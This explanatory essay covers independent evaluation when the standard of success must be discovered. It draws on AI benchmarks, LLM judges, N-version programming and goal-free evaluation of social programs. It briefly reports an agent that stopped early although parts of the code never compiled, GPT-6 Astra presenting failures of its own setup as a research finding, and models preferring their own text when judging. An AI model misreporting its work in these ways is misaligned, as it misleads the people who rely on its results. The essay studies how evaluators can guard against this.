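# Independent Evaluation When the Standard of Success Must Be Discovered

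## Checking a known standard and discovering an unknown one

Evaluation means finding out how good something is and reaching a verdict that people can act on. For example, a ministry evaluates a job-training program before renewing its budget, and a customer evaluates software before buying it. An evaluation is independent when the evaluator is someone other than the *evaluated party*, the person, organization or AI system whose work is being judged.

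Some evaluators know the *completion standard*, the conditions that the work must meet to count as finished and successful, before they begin. If the parties wrote down and agreed on those conditions beforehand, the conditions are *acceptance criteria*, and an evaluation that only checks whether the work meets them is a *compliance check*. A building inspector with a code book does compliance checks. Other evaluators have no such list, or have one that leaves out most of what matters, so they must *discover the standard* by working out during the evaluation which conditions the work should have to meet. An evaluator who is still deciding what success would look like is easier to sway than one with a checklist, and so has more reason to keep the evaluated party at a distance.

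### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) into a single index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and people graded the results against what Epoch expects of an employee. None of the six models, including the two index leaders, met that standard.

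The graders work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained the method in *We tried to automate Epoch* when they published an earlier round of the test in October. Each task's rubric lists the criteria Epoch would use to judge a human employee. A model's score is the share of those criteria that its output meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

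The leaders in October were two older models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 65%. Hong and colleagues point out, however, that a reviewer would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a human had submitted it. The models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them a text budget so small that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from but produced a cluttered chart, unlike the clean one an Epoch designer drew.

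The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. This suggests how a model can top an index and still fall short in an office. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade because somebody has already decided what a right answer is, but in some work, deciding that is a large part of the job. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since the set of tasks is small and the results were judged by one organization's taste.

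### The four steps of an evaluation

Whatever its object, an evaluation has four steps. The scheme comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven, who wrote at length on the logic of evaluation. The evaluator has to:

1. choose the criteria, the respects in which the work should be good;
2. set the level that the work must reach on each criterion;
3. measure how the work does on each;
4. combine the measurements into a verdict.

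For a chart, readability is a criterion, and "a newcomer gets the main point within ten seconds" is a level. Showing the chart to five newcomers is a measurement. The rule that an unreadable chart fails no matter how attractive it is specifies how to combine the criteria.

In a compliance check, the evaluator starts with the criteria, the required levels, and usually the rule for combining them. The evaluator still has to take measurements, which can be hard, but a mistake in measuring is a mistake of fact. An evaluator who has to discover the standard must also work out the criteria and levels, and may therefore accurately measure something that does not matter.

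People tend to overlook the rule for combining scores, though it can decide the result. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from the data vendor Surge AI, gives agents 50 professional tax assignments spread over 1,789 files. An attempt passes if it scores at least 95% on the rubric. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. Had Surge AI set the threshold at 60%, the pass rate would presumably be much higher for the same tax returns. Epoch's 65% is likewise consistent with its verdict of "not good enough", because 65% is the average score for the work and Epoch uses a bar of 100% to decide what to do with it.

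Engineers use an older pair of terms for a closely related distinction. *Verification* checks whether the builders made the thing as specified, and *validation* checks whether they made the right thing for its intended use. *Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) takes the pair from Robert Sargent's work on simulation models and applies it to programs that describe physical systems, such as a heating plant or a circuit. Such a program may compile and run without errors and still violate the physics it is supposed to represent, so a successful run verifies something about the code but doesn't show that the program describes the system correctly.

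A compliance check is verification, because the evaluator only compares the work with the specification. If the specification is bad, work can satisfy it in every detail and still be useless. Validation judges the work against its intended use, so the evaluator may discover conditions nobody wrote down. Verification and validation don't correspond perfectly to checking a known standard and discovering an unknown one, though. Once someone has turned the intended use into written tests, checking the work against those tests is verification again, and someone else has already done the validation.

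### Two known standards

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an *agent*, an AI model that uses tools to work toward a goal over many steps. Such agents tend to stop too soon. VentureBeat describes a code migration in which the agent finished and everything looked fine, but several pieces of the program had never compiled, and people took days to notice. To address this, Anthropic added a goal feature that lets the user write a completion condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass, and the lint step is clean" (a lint step is an automatic check for sloppy code). Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the result against the condition. The agent continues until the condition holds, and then the tool records the success and clears the goal.

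The second model has only two possible answers, done or not done, which is why Haiku, a small and cheap Anthropic model, is enough for the job by default. The user has already defined success. Anthropic advises users to name one measurable end state, such as a test result or an empty queue, state how the agent should prove it, and add anything that must not change along the way, such as the other test files. In terms of the four steps, the end state supplies a criterion and its level, the stated proof supplies the method of measurement, and the constraints are further criteria that rule out shortcuts. This leaves the second model very little to decide. If the tests in that folder miss the bug that the user cares about, the model will declare the work done, and its answer will be correct under the condition the user wrote. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that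 the loop works best for work with a verifiable end state and that a human should decide where design judgment comes in. That is a practitioner's opinion, not a test result, but it follows from how the feature works.

Wang's benchmark is a more elaborate known standard, and it shows how much labor can go into one. Its 232 tasks use Modelica, a language for describing physical systems with equations. In 132 tasks the agent repairs a faulty model, in 50 it builds a model from an engineering brief, and in 50 it tunes the parameters of a fixed model. Wang wrote a contract for each task and froze it before any agent started. The agent sees the brief, the files it may use, the public constraints and the required output format. The rest of the contract, including any private scenarios and response measurements, stays outside the agent's workspace. The agent submits once and cannot revise its work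 in response to the verdict.

For a task $t$ and a submission $x$, the verdict that Wang defines comes to this:

$$\operatorname{PASS}(t,x) = \prod_{g \in G_t} g(x), \qquad G_t \subseteq \{I, M, C, S, B\}$$

Here $G_t$ is the set of gates that apply to the task. Each gate $g$ gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. $I$ is the gate for the interface of the submission, $M$ for constraints on the model or its parameters, $C$ for whether the Modelica software accepts the model, $S$ for whether the simulation runs, and $B$ for whether the simulated system behaves as the task requires. For example, a brief might require that pressure return to a target range after a change in load. The product is 1, a pass, only if every gate in the set gives 1, so excellent behavior cannot make up for a broken interface.

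The quality of a contract of this sort depends on its author's choices. As Wang writes, "Independence alone does not make an evaluator correct." A wrong tolerance or a flipped sign convention would make the evaluator pass bad work or reject good work, so Wang tested the evaluators. For every building and tuning task, an answer known to be valid had to pass, and variants that ran properly but deliberately missed the target had to fail because of their behavior. Wang also checked that each private contract did not contradict the public brief or insist on one literal way of meeting it.

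The behavior gate caught 25 failures that an evaluator would have missed by checking only whether the models ran. Wang compared two *harnesses*, the instructions, tools and surrounding program that turn a language model into an agent. One was Claude Code, and the other was Pufibara, which Wang designed for this kind of engineering. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both, Claude Code submitted models that ran but behaved wrongly on 21 of the 38 hard building tasks, while Pufibara did so on four. The comparison between harnesses needs some caution, because each harness attempted each task only once and Wang built both the benchmark and Pufibara. Whichever harness is better, the count is strong evidence that a model can run without being right.

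The repair tasks have no behavior gate. Both harnesses passed between 124 and 131 of the 132 repair tasks, and between 26 and 35 of the 50 building tasks. Wang attributes the difference to the more direct feedback the agent gets from repair, which is surely part of the explanation. Another part may be that nobody checked whether the repaired models behave properly.

Wang's evaluator has the full standard, which is hidden from the agent, so only the agent has to discover it. Pufibara gives the agent a ledger in which to list the requirements it has found in the brief and, for each one, what to observe, under which scenario, and what result would count as meeting it. The evaluator ignores this ledger, so an agent gains nothing by convincing itself of an easy reading of the brief. In other systems, the two sides agree on the criteria together, as Anthropic's app-building agents do when they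 negotiate a contract before the work begins.

### Why a standard may be missing

The most ordinary reason a standard has to be discovered is that the request was short. A shopkeeper who asks an agent for a booking page for a bicycle shop may have firm views on double bookings, refunds and how the page should look on a phone, but not mention them. An evaluator can often fill such gaps by asking, or by working out what any bicycle shop would need.

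Evaluation is harder when the client could not have written a list of requirements even with time to do so. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried in February 2026 to get AI models to do parts of Ho's own job. One task was for Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article that Ho had already written. The model received the survey questions and all the results, along with earlier posts to show the house style. Ho would count the task as complete if the article was good enough that Ho would want to use it, which is a sensible standard but impossible to check against a list.

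The first draft was stiff, had no graphs or links to sources, and left out some of the survey questions. Ho gave two rounds of feedback, around forty comments of a sentence or two each. The next versions fixed some problems and introduced new ones, and in the end Ho preferred to rewrite the piece from scratch. Some of the comments, such as "include graphs", could have gone into the original request. But even after both rounds, the article contained terms that the model had not explained to Ho's liking, and it is hard to see how anyone could list those before a draft exists. Clients can also leave out a requirement because they don't know a relevant fact. For example, Surge AI's tax agents must spot issues that the client may have overlooked and so could not have included in the instructions.

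The most troublesome case is when people form their criteria only as they look at the outputs. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for the output of language models. EvalGen suggests criteria and drafts several checks for each one, some as code and some as instructions to another language model. The user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades. The design depends on users knowing what they want and needing help only to express it.

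Nine industry practitioners tried the tool on a task of pulling well-known names out of tweets, and the assumption did not hold up. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. They added new criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of failure, and they reinterpreted old ones as they saw more examples. Shankar and colleagues concluded that some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs people see, so nobody could have fixed them in advance.

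That finding can be read in two ways. On the milder reading, the participants had stable preferences all along and the outputs reminded them what those were, much as Ho surely disliked unexplained terms before Claude wrote any. If so, a patient evaluator who looks at enough examples will arrive at the standard and can freeze it. On the stronger reading, a different batch of outputs would have led the same person to a different standard, so there is no fixed standard to find. A qualitative study with nine people can show that drift happens, but not which reading is right or how often drift changes a verdict. The difference matters in practice because, on the stronger reading, whoever picks the outputs that the evaluator sees first also influences the standard.

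### Between the two kinds

Most real evaluations fall somewhere between checking a known standard and discovering an unknown one. One example is the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional made for the same project, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. The professional's work sets the level of quality the AI must reach, but not the criteria for judging it. For example, the AI's animation may be smoother than the professional's but get the client's product slightly wrong. Nobody has written down which of these a paying client would care about, so the evaluator has to decide.

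In Epoch's own test, the gap is in a different place. The rubric states the criteria, but graders still have to discover what counts as meeting them. For the pilot experiment with too small a budget, a rubric might well include an item requiring that the conclusions follow from the data. It would be unlikely to specify that the 22% of runs without an answer are a flaw in the setup and not a finding, because nobody thinks of that mistake until a model makes it. The grader has to recognize the mistake first and then work out which rubric item it falls under.

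Even standards as fixed as the Modelica contracts had to be discovered. Wang had to decide which scenarios mattered for each system and how far a response could stray from its target, and a pass covers only those scenarios. Users of Claude Code's goal feature make a similar discovery when the tool reports success but they open the program, find it inadequate and write a better condition. The second model checks compliance each time, while the user works out the standard between checks.

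## Why isolation matters more when the standard is unknown

When a complete written standard exists, a builder can get bad work passed by tampering with the checks, for example by editing the test files, or by persuading the evaluator to interpret a failed result leniently. Wang's benchmark guards against tampering by keeping part of each contract outside the agent's workspace. But the builder cannot remove a condition from the standard, because the conditions were fixed before the evaluation began.

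Where nobody has written the standard, the builder can also influence what the evaluator checks in the first place. This can happen without any bad intent:

1. An evaluator without a list has to get its conditions from somewhere, such as the request, the future users, the work itself or the builder.
2. The builder's account is usually the cheapest source, since it already explains what the work is supposed to do and how.
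3. The builder tried to meet the conditions it had in mind, so its work is most likely to fail on the ones it never thought of.
4. Those conditions are missing from its account too. An evaluator who relies on the account therefore checks the work where it is strong and skips the places where it is weak.

In this way the builder's oversights become the evaluator's. Suppose the agent that built a bicycle shop's booking page never considered that two customers might book the same slot at the same moment. The agent reports in its summary that customers can pick a service and a time and receive a confirmation. The evaluator tests these steps correctly and finds that they work, so it wrongly passes a page that will double-book the mechanic when two customers choose the same slot at once.

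An honest builder can save the evaluator time by pointing out known weaknesses, such as deliberate shortcuts, but can't point out oversights. A written standard doesn't solve this if the builder writes it, because the acceptance criteria will have the same gaps.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 20 requirements matter to the shopkeeper and the builder overlooks each with probability 0.2, so it misses 4 on average. For simplicity, suppose also that it correctly builds everything it thinks of. An evaluator who uses the builder's list will check 16 requirements on average, pass them all, and find none of the missing ones.

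A second evaluator draws up a separate list from the request and from talking to customers, and overlooks each requirement with probability 0.3, or 6 of the 20 on average. This evaluator is less thorough than the builder, who missed 4. But if their errors are independent, the evaluator overlooks only 30% of the builder's omissions, or 1.2 on average, and finds the other 2.8.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because some requirements are easy for anyone to forget. Suppose the evaluator has a 0.7 chance of overlooking each requirement the builder overlooked. On average, the evaluator then finds only 1.2 of the builder's 4 omissions, and 2.8 remain. This can happen even if the evaluator is no more careless overall and still misses 6 requirements, with 2.8 among the builder's omissions and 3.2 among the other 16 requirements.

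In general, let $n$ be the number of requirements that matter, $b$ the probability that the builder overlooks one, and $c$ the probability that the evaluator overlooks a requirement given that the builder did. The expected number of omissions that remain, $R$, and the expected number that the evaluator finds, $F$, are

$$R = n\,b\,c, \qquad F = n\,b\,(1-c).$$

Copying the builder's list makes $c$ equal to 1. With independent errors, $c$ equals $e$, the evaluator's overall probability of overlooking a requirement. Between these, $c$ depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two parties' oversights:

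$$c = e + \rho\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)(1-b)}{b}}$$

In the example, raising $c$ from 0.3 to 0.7 requires a correlation of about 0.44. Hiring a more thorough evaluator reduces $e$, but this doesn't help if the evaluator works from the builder's list.

A separate list has a cost as well, because the evaluator may invent requirements. It might insist on user accounts with passwords for a shop whose customers come twice a year. Let $m$ be the number of such false requirements, $K$ the cost of acting on one, and $L$ the loss from one real requirement that stays unmet. The value of the separate list, compared with using the builder's, is

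$$V = L\,n\,b\,(1-c) - K\,m.$$

Suppose the evaluator invents two requirements, and each does as much harm as a missed one. If errors are independent, the evaluator also finds 2.8 real omissions, for a net gain of 0.8. If $c$ is 0.7, it finds only 1.2, for a net loss of 0.8, and the shopkeeper would have done better without the second list. The list is worth having only if the share of real requirements among the evaluator's additions exceeds $K/(K+L)$, which is one half when $K = L$.

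The order of work matters. If an evaluator writes its own list before reading the builder's, the builder can't influence that first list, and the evaluator can still add anything it missed. The builder can then explain why some of the evaluator's additions make no sense, though it may also talk the evaluator out of some good ones.

### Five kinds of isolation

"Independent" can mean several things, and an evaluator may be independent in one respect and not in another.

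- *Isolation of role* means that the builder does not judge its own work. A colleague can do it, or a fresh session of the same AI model.
- *Isolation of context* means that the evaluator does not see the builder's reasoning or its summary of what it did. An evaluator who knows the reasons for a fault may start excusing it, which is a problem that Qwen's developers met in their evaluator agent for code repositories.
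- *Isolation from stated goals* means that the evaluator does not learn what the builder set out to achieve. In goal-free evaluation of social programs, a screener keeps this information from the evaluator.
- *Isolation of errors* means that the evaluator tends to make different mistakes from the builder. With AI systems, people usually try to get this by using a different model, or one with different training.
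- *Isolation of control* means that the builder does not set the evaluator's pay, cannot veto the report, and does not choose what the evaluator gets to examine.

In the formula, context, stated goals and errors all affect $c$, the chance that the evaluator shares an oversight with the builder. Isolation of role alone does little to reduce $c$, since a colleague who reads the builder's summary may adopt its list. Control works differently, because a company that can veto a report may suppress an omission the evaluator has found, and one that limits access may prevent the evaluator from looking where the omission is.

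A compliance check needs fewer kinds of isolation. The written standard is the stated goal, so hiding it from the evaluator would make no sense. The builder's reasoning can affect how the evaluator interprets a result, but not which conditions apply. The client's control over the evaluator matters in both kinds of evaluation, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to interpret a borderline measurement favorably. An evaluator who also decides what to measure can please the client less visibly, by not asking questions that might have unwelcome answers.

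### How independent separate work really is

Isolating the evaluator's context can stop it from copying the builder's oversights, but the two can still make the same ones independently. Software engineers have studied a similar problem in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority's answer is used. The method is most valuable if the versions fail independently, because a majority will then rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

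Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

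Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight did. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs with more than one failure would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

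Having the same teachers does not by itself explain the students' common faults, because in a preliminary analysis all of these faults involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs. One Irvine program also failed on all 323, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. For that pair, $e$ is below 0.001 and $c$ is 1.

Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry and arithmetic. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes. They had asked the programmers which parts of the task were hardest, and the answers were surprisingly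 similar, so perhaps some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

AI models show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different company's agent often made no difference. In 158 pairs of programs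 from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also found that redundancy still helps. When they combined the programs into every possible group of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures dropped from 387 to 131 per million. This drop is less impressive than it sounds, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and a vote easily removes one bad program's errors. Like a second opinion, a vote is good at catching mistakes that only one party would make, but the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs where at least two of their three programs were wrong together.

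Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of independence survives for twelve models on 224 programming problems. If one program fails $F_i$ of $T$ tests and another fails $F_j$, independence predicts $F_iF_j/T$ shared failures, as in the worked example, where $4 \times 6/20 = 1.2$. On average, about 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than that, rising to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

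Nogueira and colleagues then compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have brought. Groups of three achieved 43% of it and groups of five 44%, but these figures fell to 27% and 24% when all the programs in a group came from the same model. Changing the prompt, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. This weakens the case for the popular arrangement in which the evaluator is the builder's own model with an instruction to be critical. A different model is better, but in this study it still provided less than half the gain that independence would. Most of the twelve models were old or small by late 2026 standards, and the stronger ones had more distinctive failures, so newer models may do somewhat better.

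A model may also favor its own work when judging it. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues that established a causal link between a model's ability to recognize its own text and its preference for that text. Removing the author's name is therefore not enough, since the model may still recognize the style. This is a reason to isolate errors even when the evaluator has no contact with the builder.

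None of these experiments measures $c$ for an evaluation with an unknown standard. The programmers and models had a detailed specification and made mistakes in carrying it out, whereas an evaluator of the booking page has to think of the requirements. A vague request leaves more room for interpretation, which might make two readers' oversights more different. It might also make them more alike, because both readers fall back on the same conventional idea of a booking page. For two copies of one model, more similar oversights seem more likely. The coding results make it hard to believe that $c$ is close to $e$ without direct evidence.

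### What an evaluator still needs to see

The main objection to isolation is that it removes information the evaluator needs. The builder of the booking page may know that the shop has only one mechanic, or that the payment company doesn't allow refunds after 30 days. An evaluator who doesn't know these facts will miss faults and demand things nobody wants.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied what happens when an AI judge lacks the facts that an output must respect. They ran the same judge model, with the same scoring, in two conditions on seven public datasets. The "informed" judge saw the material the output had to respect, such as the passages an answer relied on or the instruction a response had to follow. The "blind" judge evaluated the output without this material.

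In one case, a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information. This reads like a sensible refusal to guess, and the blind judge found nothing wrong with it in three reviews. The informed judge flagged it because one of the passages gave a price range per square foot.

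A better judge did not make up for a missing document. Kumar and colleagues tested three models as judges on 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

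Blind judges were most harmful when another model acted on their feedback. In this experiment, models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required length or keyword. Each model then revised its own responses once, and a program counted how many constraints the revised responses met.

| Feedback before the revision | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Blind judge | 70% |
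| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Informed judge | 88% |
| Exact list of the failed constraints | 90% |

The responses had met 84% of the constraints before any revision, so the blind judge's feedback made them worse. The revisions fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the broken ones, and the rest were side effects of other edits. These false complaints are the $m$ of the worked example, and here they did far more harm than the judge did good by finding real faults. On a subset of the responses, each round of blind feedback lowered the share of constraints met, from 85% at the start to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

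This blind judge had unusually little information, since it did not even see the instruction. But in a more realistic version, where the judge saw the user's request and lacked only the constraints, the share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. It is less clear that informed feedback helps. It worked only slightly better than a bare instruction to revise, and on arithmetic problems it broke more solutions than it fixed. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Haiku 4.5, informed feedback improved the results on all three datasets they tried. They had also committed to 83 testable predictions before running the experiments. They tested 81, and only 32 met the bar they had set. The contrast between blind and informed judges mostly held up, but much of the underlying theory did not.

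Extra information sometimes made the judge worse. On a set of news summaries, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769 when it had the original article. When it also had a good human-written summary, the score fell to 0.618 because the judge began to reject correct sentences that the human summary did not contain. A reference answer raised the score on questions with a single correct answer. But an article has many acceptable summaries, so one good example reflects its author's choices, and the judge treated those choices as requirements. When the standard is unknown, a builder's description of what it meant to do could plausibly mislead an evaluator in a similar way, though Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

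Even the request can mislead a judge that cannot check the facts. On one set of questions, a judge flagged 20% of the correct answers as wrong when it saw only the answers, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and then mark down anything that disagreed. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

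Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft built a system that looks for errors in AI meeting assistants, which answer questions about a meeting from its transcript. A planner picks a type of question that may cause trouble, such as who first raised an objection. A generator writes the question, the assistant answers it, and a scorer rates the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. The scorer sees the transcript, the question and the answer, but not the planner's strategy, because seeing that a question is meant as a trap may bias it toward finding a failure.

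The system exposed a failure with 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% when it chose the question types at random. This is evidence that the planner helps. It doesn't show whether hiding the strategy from the scorer helps, because the scorer was blind to it in both conditions and Khairy and colleagues never tested one that knew it. Without knowing the strategy, the scorer still caught 91.6% of 239 errors that the researchers had a model plant in good answers. However, GPT-5.2 both planted the errors and powers the scorer, so the test isolated context but not errors. On a separate set of answers, judged against Claude Sonnet 4's ratings, the scorer caught 81% of the bad answers, and 85% of the answers it flagged were bad.

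The measured failure rate can change with the choice of criteria even when the assistant has not improved. In one variant of the system, the scorer rated only faithfulness, and the rate fell from 7.1% to 5.2%, partly because the scorer no longer detected answers that were true but left out something important. Isolation would not have revealed these failures either, because somebody first had to realize that completeness matters.

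A sensible compromise would be to isolate the evaluator from the builder but not from the request, the users, or the environment where the work has to run. Kumar and colleagues' results are good evidence that an evaluator should see the request together with the relevant facts. By extension, they suggest that it should also be able to talk to users and run the software, though neither experiment included users or running software. Neither experiment directly supports hiding the builder's reasoning from the evaluator, because Kumar and colleagues did not vary whether the judge saw it. Their theory may count against hiding it, since it includes the steps that produced an output among the things a judge may need to know. A direct test would give the same judge the request and the working software, once with the builder's summary and once without, and count the real and false requirements it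 identifies each time.

For now, the case for withholding the summary rests on the four-step argument. The argument is good, but it is hard to apply because the builder often gives a fact and an excuse in the same sentence. For example, the evaluator needs to know that "the payment company doesn't allow refunds after 30 days", but this is also a reason to leave refunds alone. An evaluator that has already put refunds on its own list can check the claim with the payment company and then test a refund on day 29.

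## Goal-free evaluation of social programs

The people who run a social program usually write its goals, so the goals have the same gaps as a builder's list of requirements. In 1972 Michael Scriven proposed that evaluators should therefore avoid learning a program's goals, an approach he named *goal-free evaluation*.

The usual approach, then and now, is *goal-based evaluation*. The evaluator obtains the program's goals, makes them measurable, and reports how far the program achieved them. This is close to a compliance check, except that the party being evaluated often wrote the standard.

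Scriven got the idea for goal-free evaluation from product tests. *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) recounts how he noticed that the testers at Consumers Union, which published *Consumer Reports*, did not ask manufacturers what they had been trying to make. The testers set their own criteria and tested the product against them. Someone who buys a washing machine wants clean clothes and doesn't care whether the engineers met their targets. Youker studied under Scriven and has written much of the later research on goal-free evaluation, so a good part of the evidence comes from an advocate of the method.

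### Scriven's reasons

Scriven wanted evaluators to find out what a program does "without being cued as to what it is trying to do". Suppose a town pays for an after-school homework club to raise math grades. A goal-based evaluator compares grades and finds a small improvement. An evaluator who doesn't know the goal might spend some afternoons at the club, talk to families, and learn that several parents can now work full days and that some children have quit their soccer team to attend. These effects matter for deciding whether to keep the club, even though they don't concern math.

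A goal-based evaluator could look for side effects too. Scriven, quoted in Youker and Ingraham's *Goal-Free Evaluation* (2013), answered that every evaluator has to choose among "thousands of possibly relevant variables" anyway, and that having a few goals on the list is "scarcely a drop in the bucket". Knowing the goals would save little work and would draw attention away from everything else. This argument is convincing for a program with wide effects, but less so for a first-aid course, where the goals probably cover most of what matters.

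Scriven also thought that evaluators should take unintended effects as seriously as intended ones. He pointed to drug trials, where researchers have to search for side effects across the whole range of symptoms. Liver damage is just as bad for the patient whether or not anyone intended it. A goal-free evaluator does not know which effects were intended, and so cannot play down an effect for being unintended.

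Youker and Ingraham list 13 goal-free evaluations and the benefits claimed for each. An evaluation of a consortium for new farmers identified an effect that nobody had stated as a goal but that justified continuing the program. Another, which Youker carried out at a summer school in 2005, found several good effects unrelated to any stated goal. These brief accounts do not make clear whether a goal-based evaluator would have missed the same effects.

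Another reason was that stated goals can be poor guides to what a program is for. Scriven complained that people used "the rhetoric of intent" as "a substitute for evidence of success". Funders, managers and staff may also disagree about the goals, or change them halfway through. An evaluator who ignores the goals does not have to decide whose goals matter.

Scriven saw goal-free evaluation as a protection against bias. If an interested party offers a juror a large bribe, the offer damages the juror's credibility even if the juror refuses it, and courts sequester juries to prevent such contact. Similarly, a goal-free evaluator has less contact with program staff and does not know which results would confirm their claims. The protection is partial, since any evaluator can guess that the client would prefer good news.

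Some programs have no stated goals to hide from the evaluator. In 2005, anonymous donors promised to pay up to the full tuition at Michigan's colleges and universities for graduates of the public high schools in Kalamazoo, a city of 74,000 people. The donors refused to say what they wanted to achieve. Most residents saw the offer as an education program, while others thought its real purpose was to revive the local economy. An evaluator who accepts the first view might look at graduation rates, and one who accepts the second might look at house prices and new businesses. Youker and Ingraham count every evaluation of this program as goal-free by default. But an evaluator who assumes the program is about education has supplied a goal, and may develop the same tunnel vision as one who was told the goal.

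### The screener and the four principles

Youker and Ingraham set two requirements for goal-free evaluation. The evaluator must come from outside the program and be independent of its funders, designers, managers and staff. Someone else must act as the *screener*, who keeps the goals from reaching the evaluator. In *Goal-Free Evaluation In Theory & Practice*, Youker has the screener hold the first meetings with the program, edit documents and messages before the evaluator sees them, and serve as the link to the staff. For the homework club, the screener would delete a sentence about raising math grades but leave in the opening hours and the number of children. If a staff member starts to talk about goals anyway, the evaluator should interrupt.

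The screener needs little training but must know the program well enough to recognize a goal. Youker and Ingraham suggest an administrative assistant, a third party or even the client. The client seems a poor choice because it could remove inconvenient facts along with the goals. Screening by the client would therefore isolate the evaluator from the stated goals but give the client more control over the evaluation.

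A screener should remove only the goals. John Evers, who compared goal-free and goal-based evaluation in a 1980 dissertation, insisted that the method does not mean "fact-free or information-free evaluation". In practice, though, facts about a program often reveal its goals. For example, evaluators used the method to assess a city's effort to reduce unemployment and homelessness, and the program's name, Making It Work, hinted at its goals.

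Many evaluators do without a screener. *What, How, and Why?* (Youker, 2019) compared 12 goal-free evaluations and found that six used screening or another form of blinding. In five others, the evaluators took no precautions against learning the goals and simply did not ask about them or refer to them. Youker calls this approach *goal-dismissive* and suspects that it is now the most common form of goal-free evaluation, since several well-established methods in international development work this way. It is also closer to product testing, because Consumers Union's testers do not seem to take such precautions against learning a manufacturer's goals. But it lacks much of the protection Scriven wanted, since an evaluator who knows the goals may be drawn to them without noticing.

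Whether or not there is a screener, the evaluator can follow four principles that Youker published in 2013:

1. Choose relevant effects to examine, without referring to the goals.
2. Find out what occurred, again without prompting from the goals.
3. Determine whether the program can logically account for what occurred.
4. Determine how far each effect is good, bad or neutral.

Beginners often find the first principle the hardest. A goal-based evaluator can derive measurements from the goals, but a goal-free evaluator often has to start collecting data before knowing which will matter. Ernest House, who may have conducted the first modern goal-free evaluation, wrote of the "warmth and security" that a list of goals gives an evaluator. Youker and Ingraham advise starting with a description of the program, based on watching what it does and whom it serves, and expect relevant outcomes to emerge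 from that.

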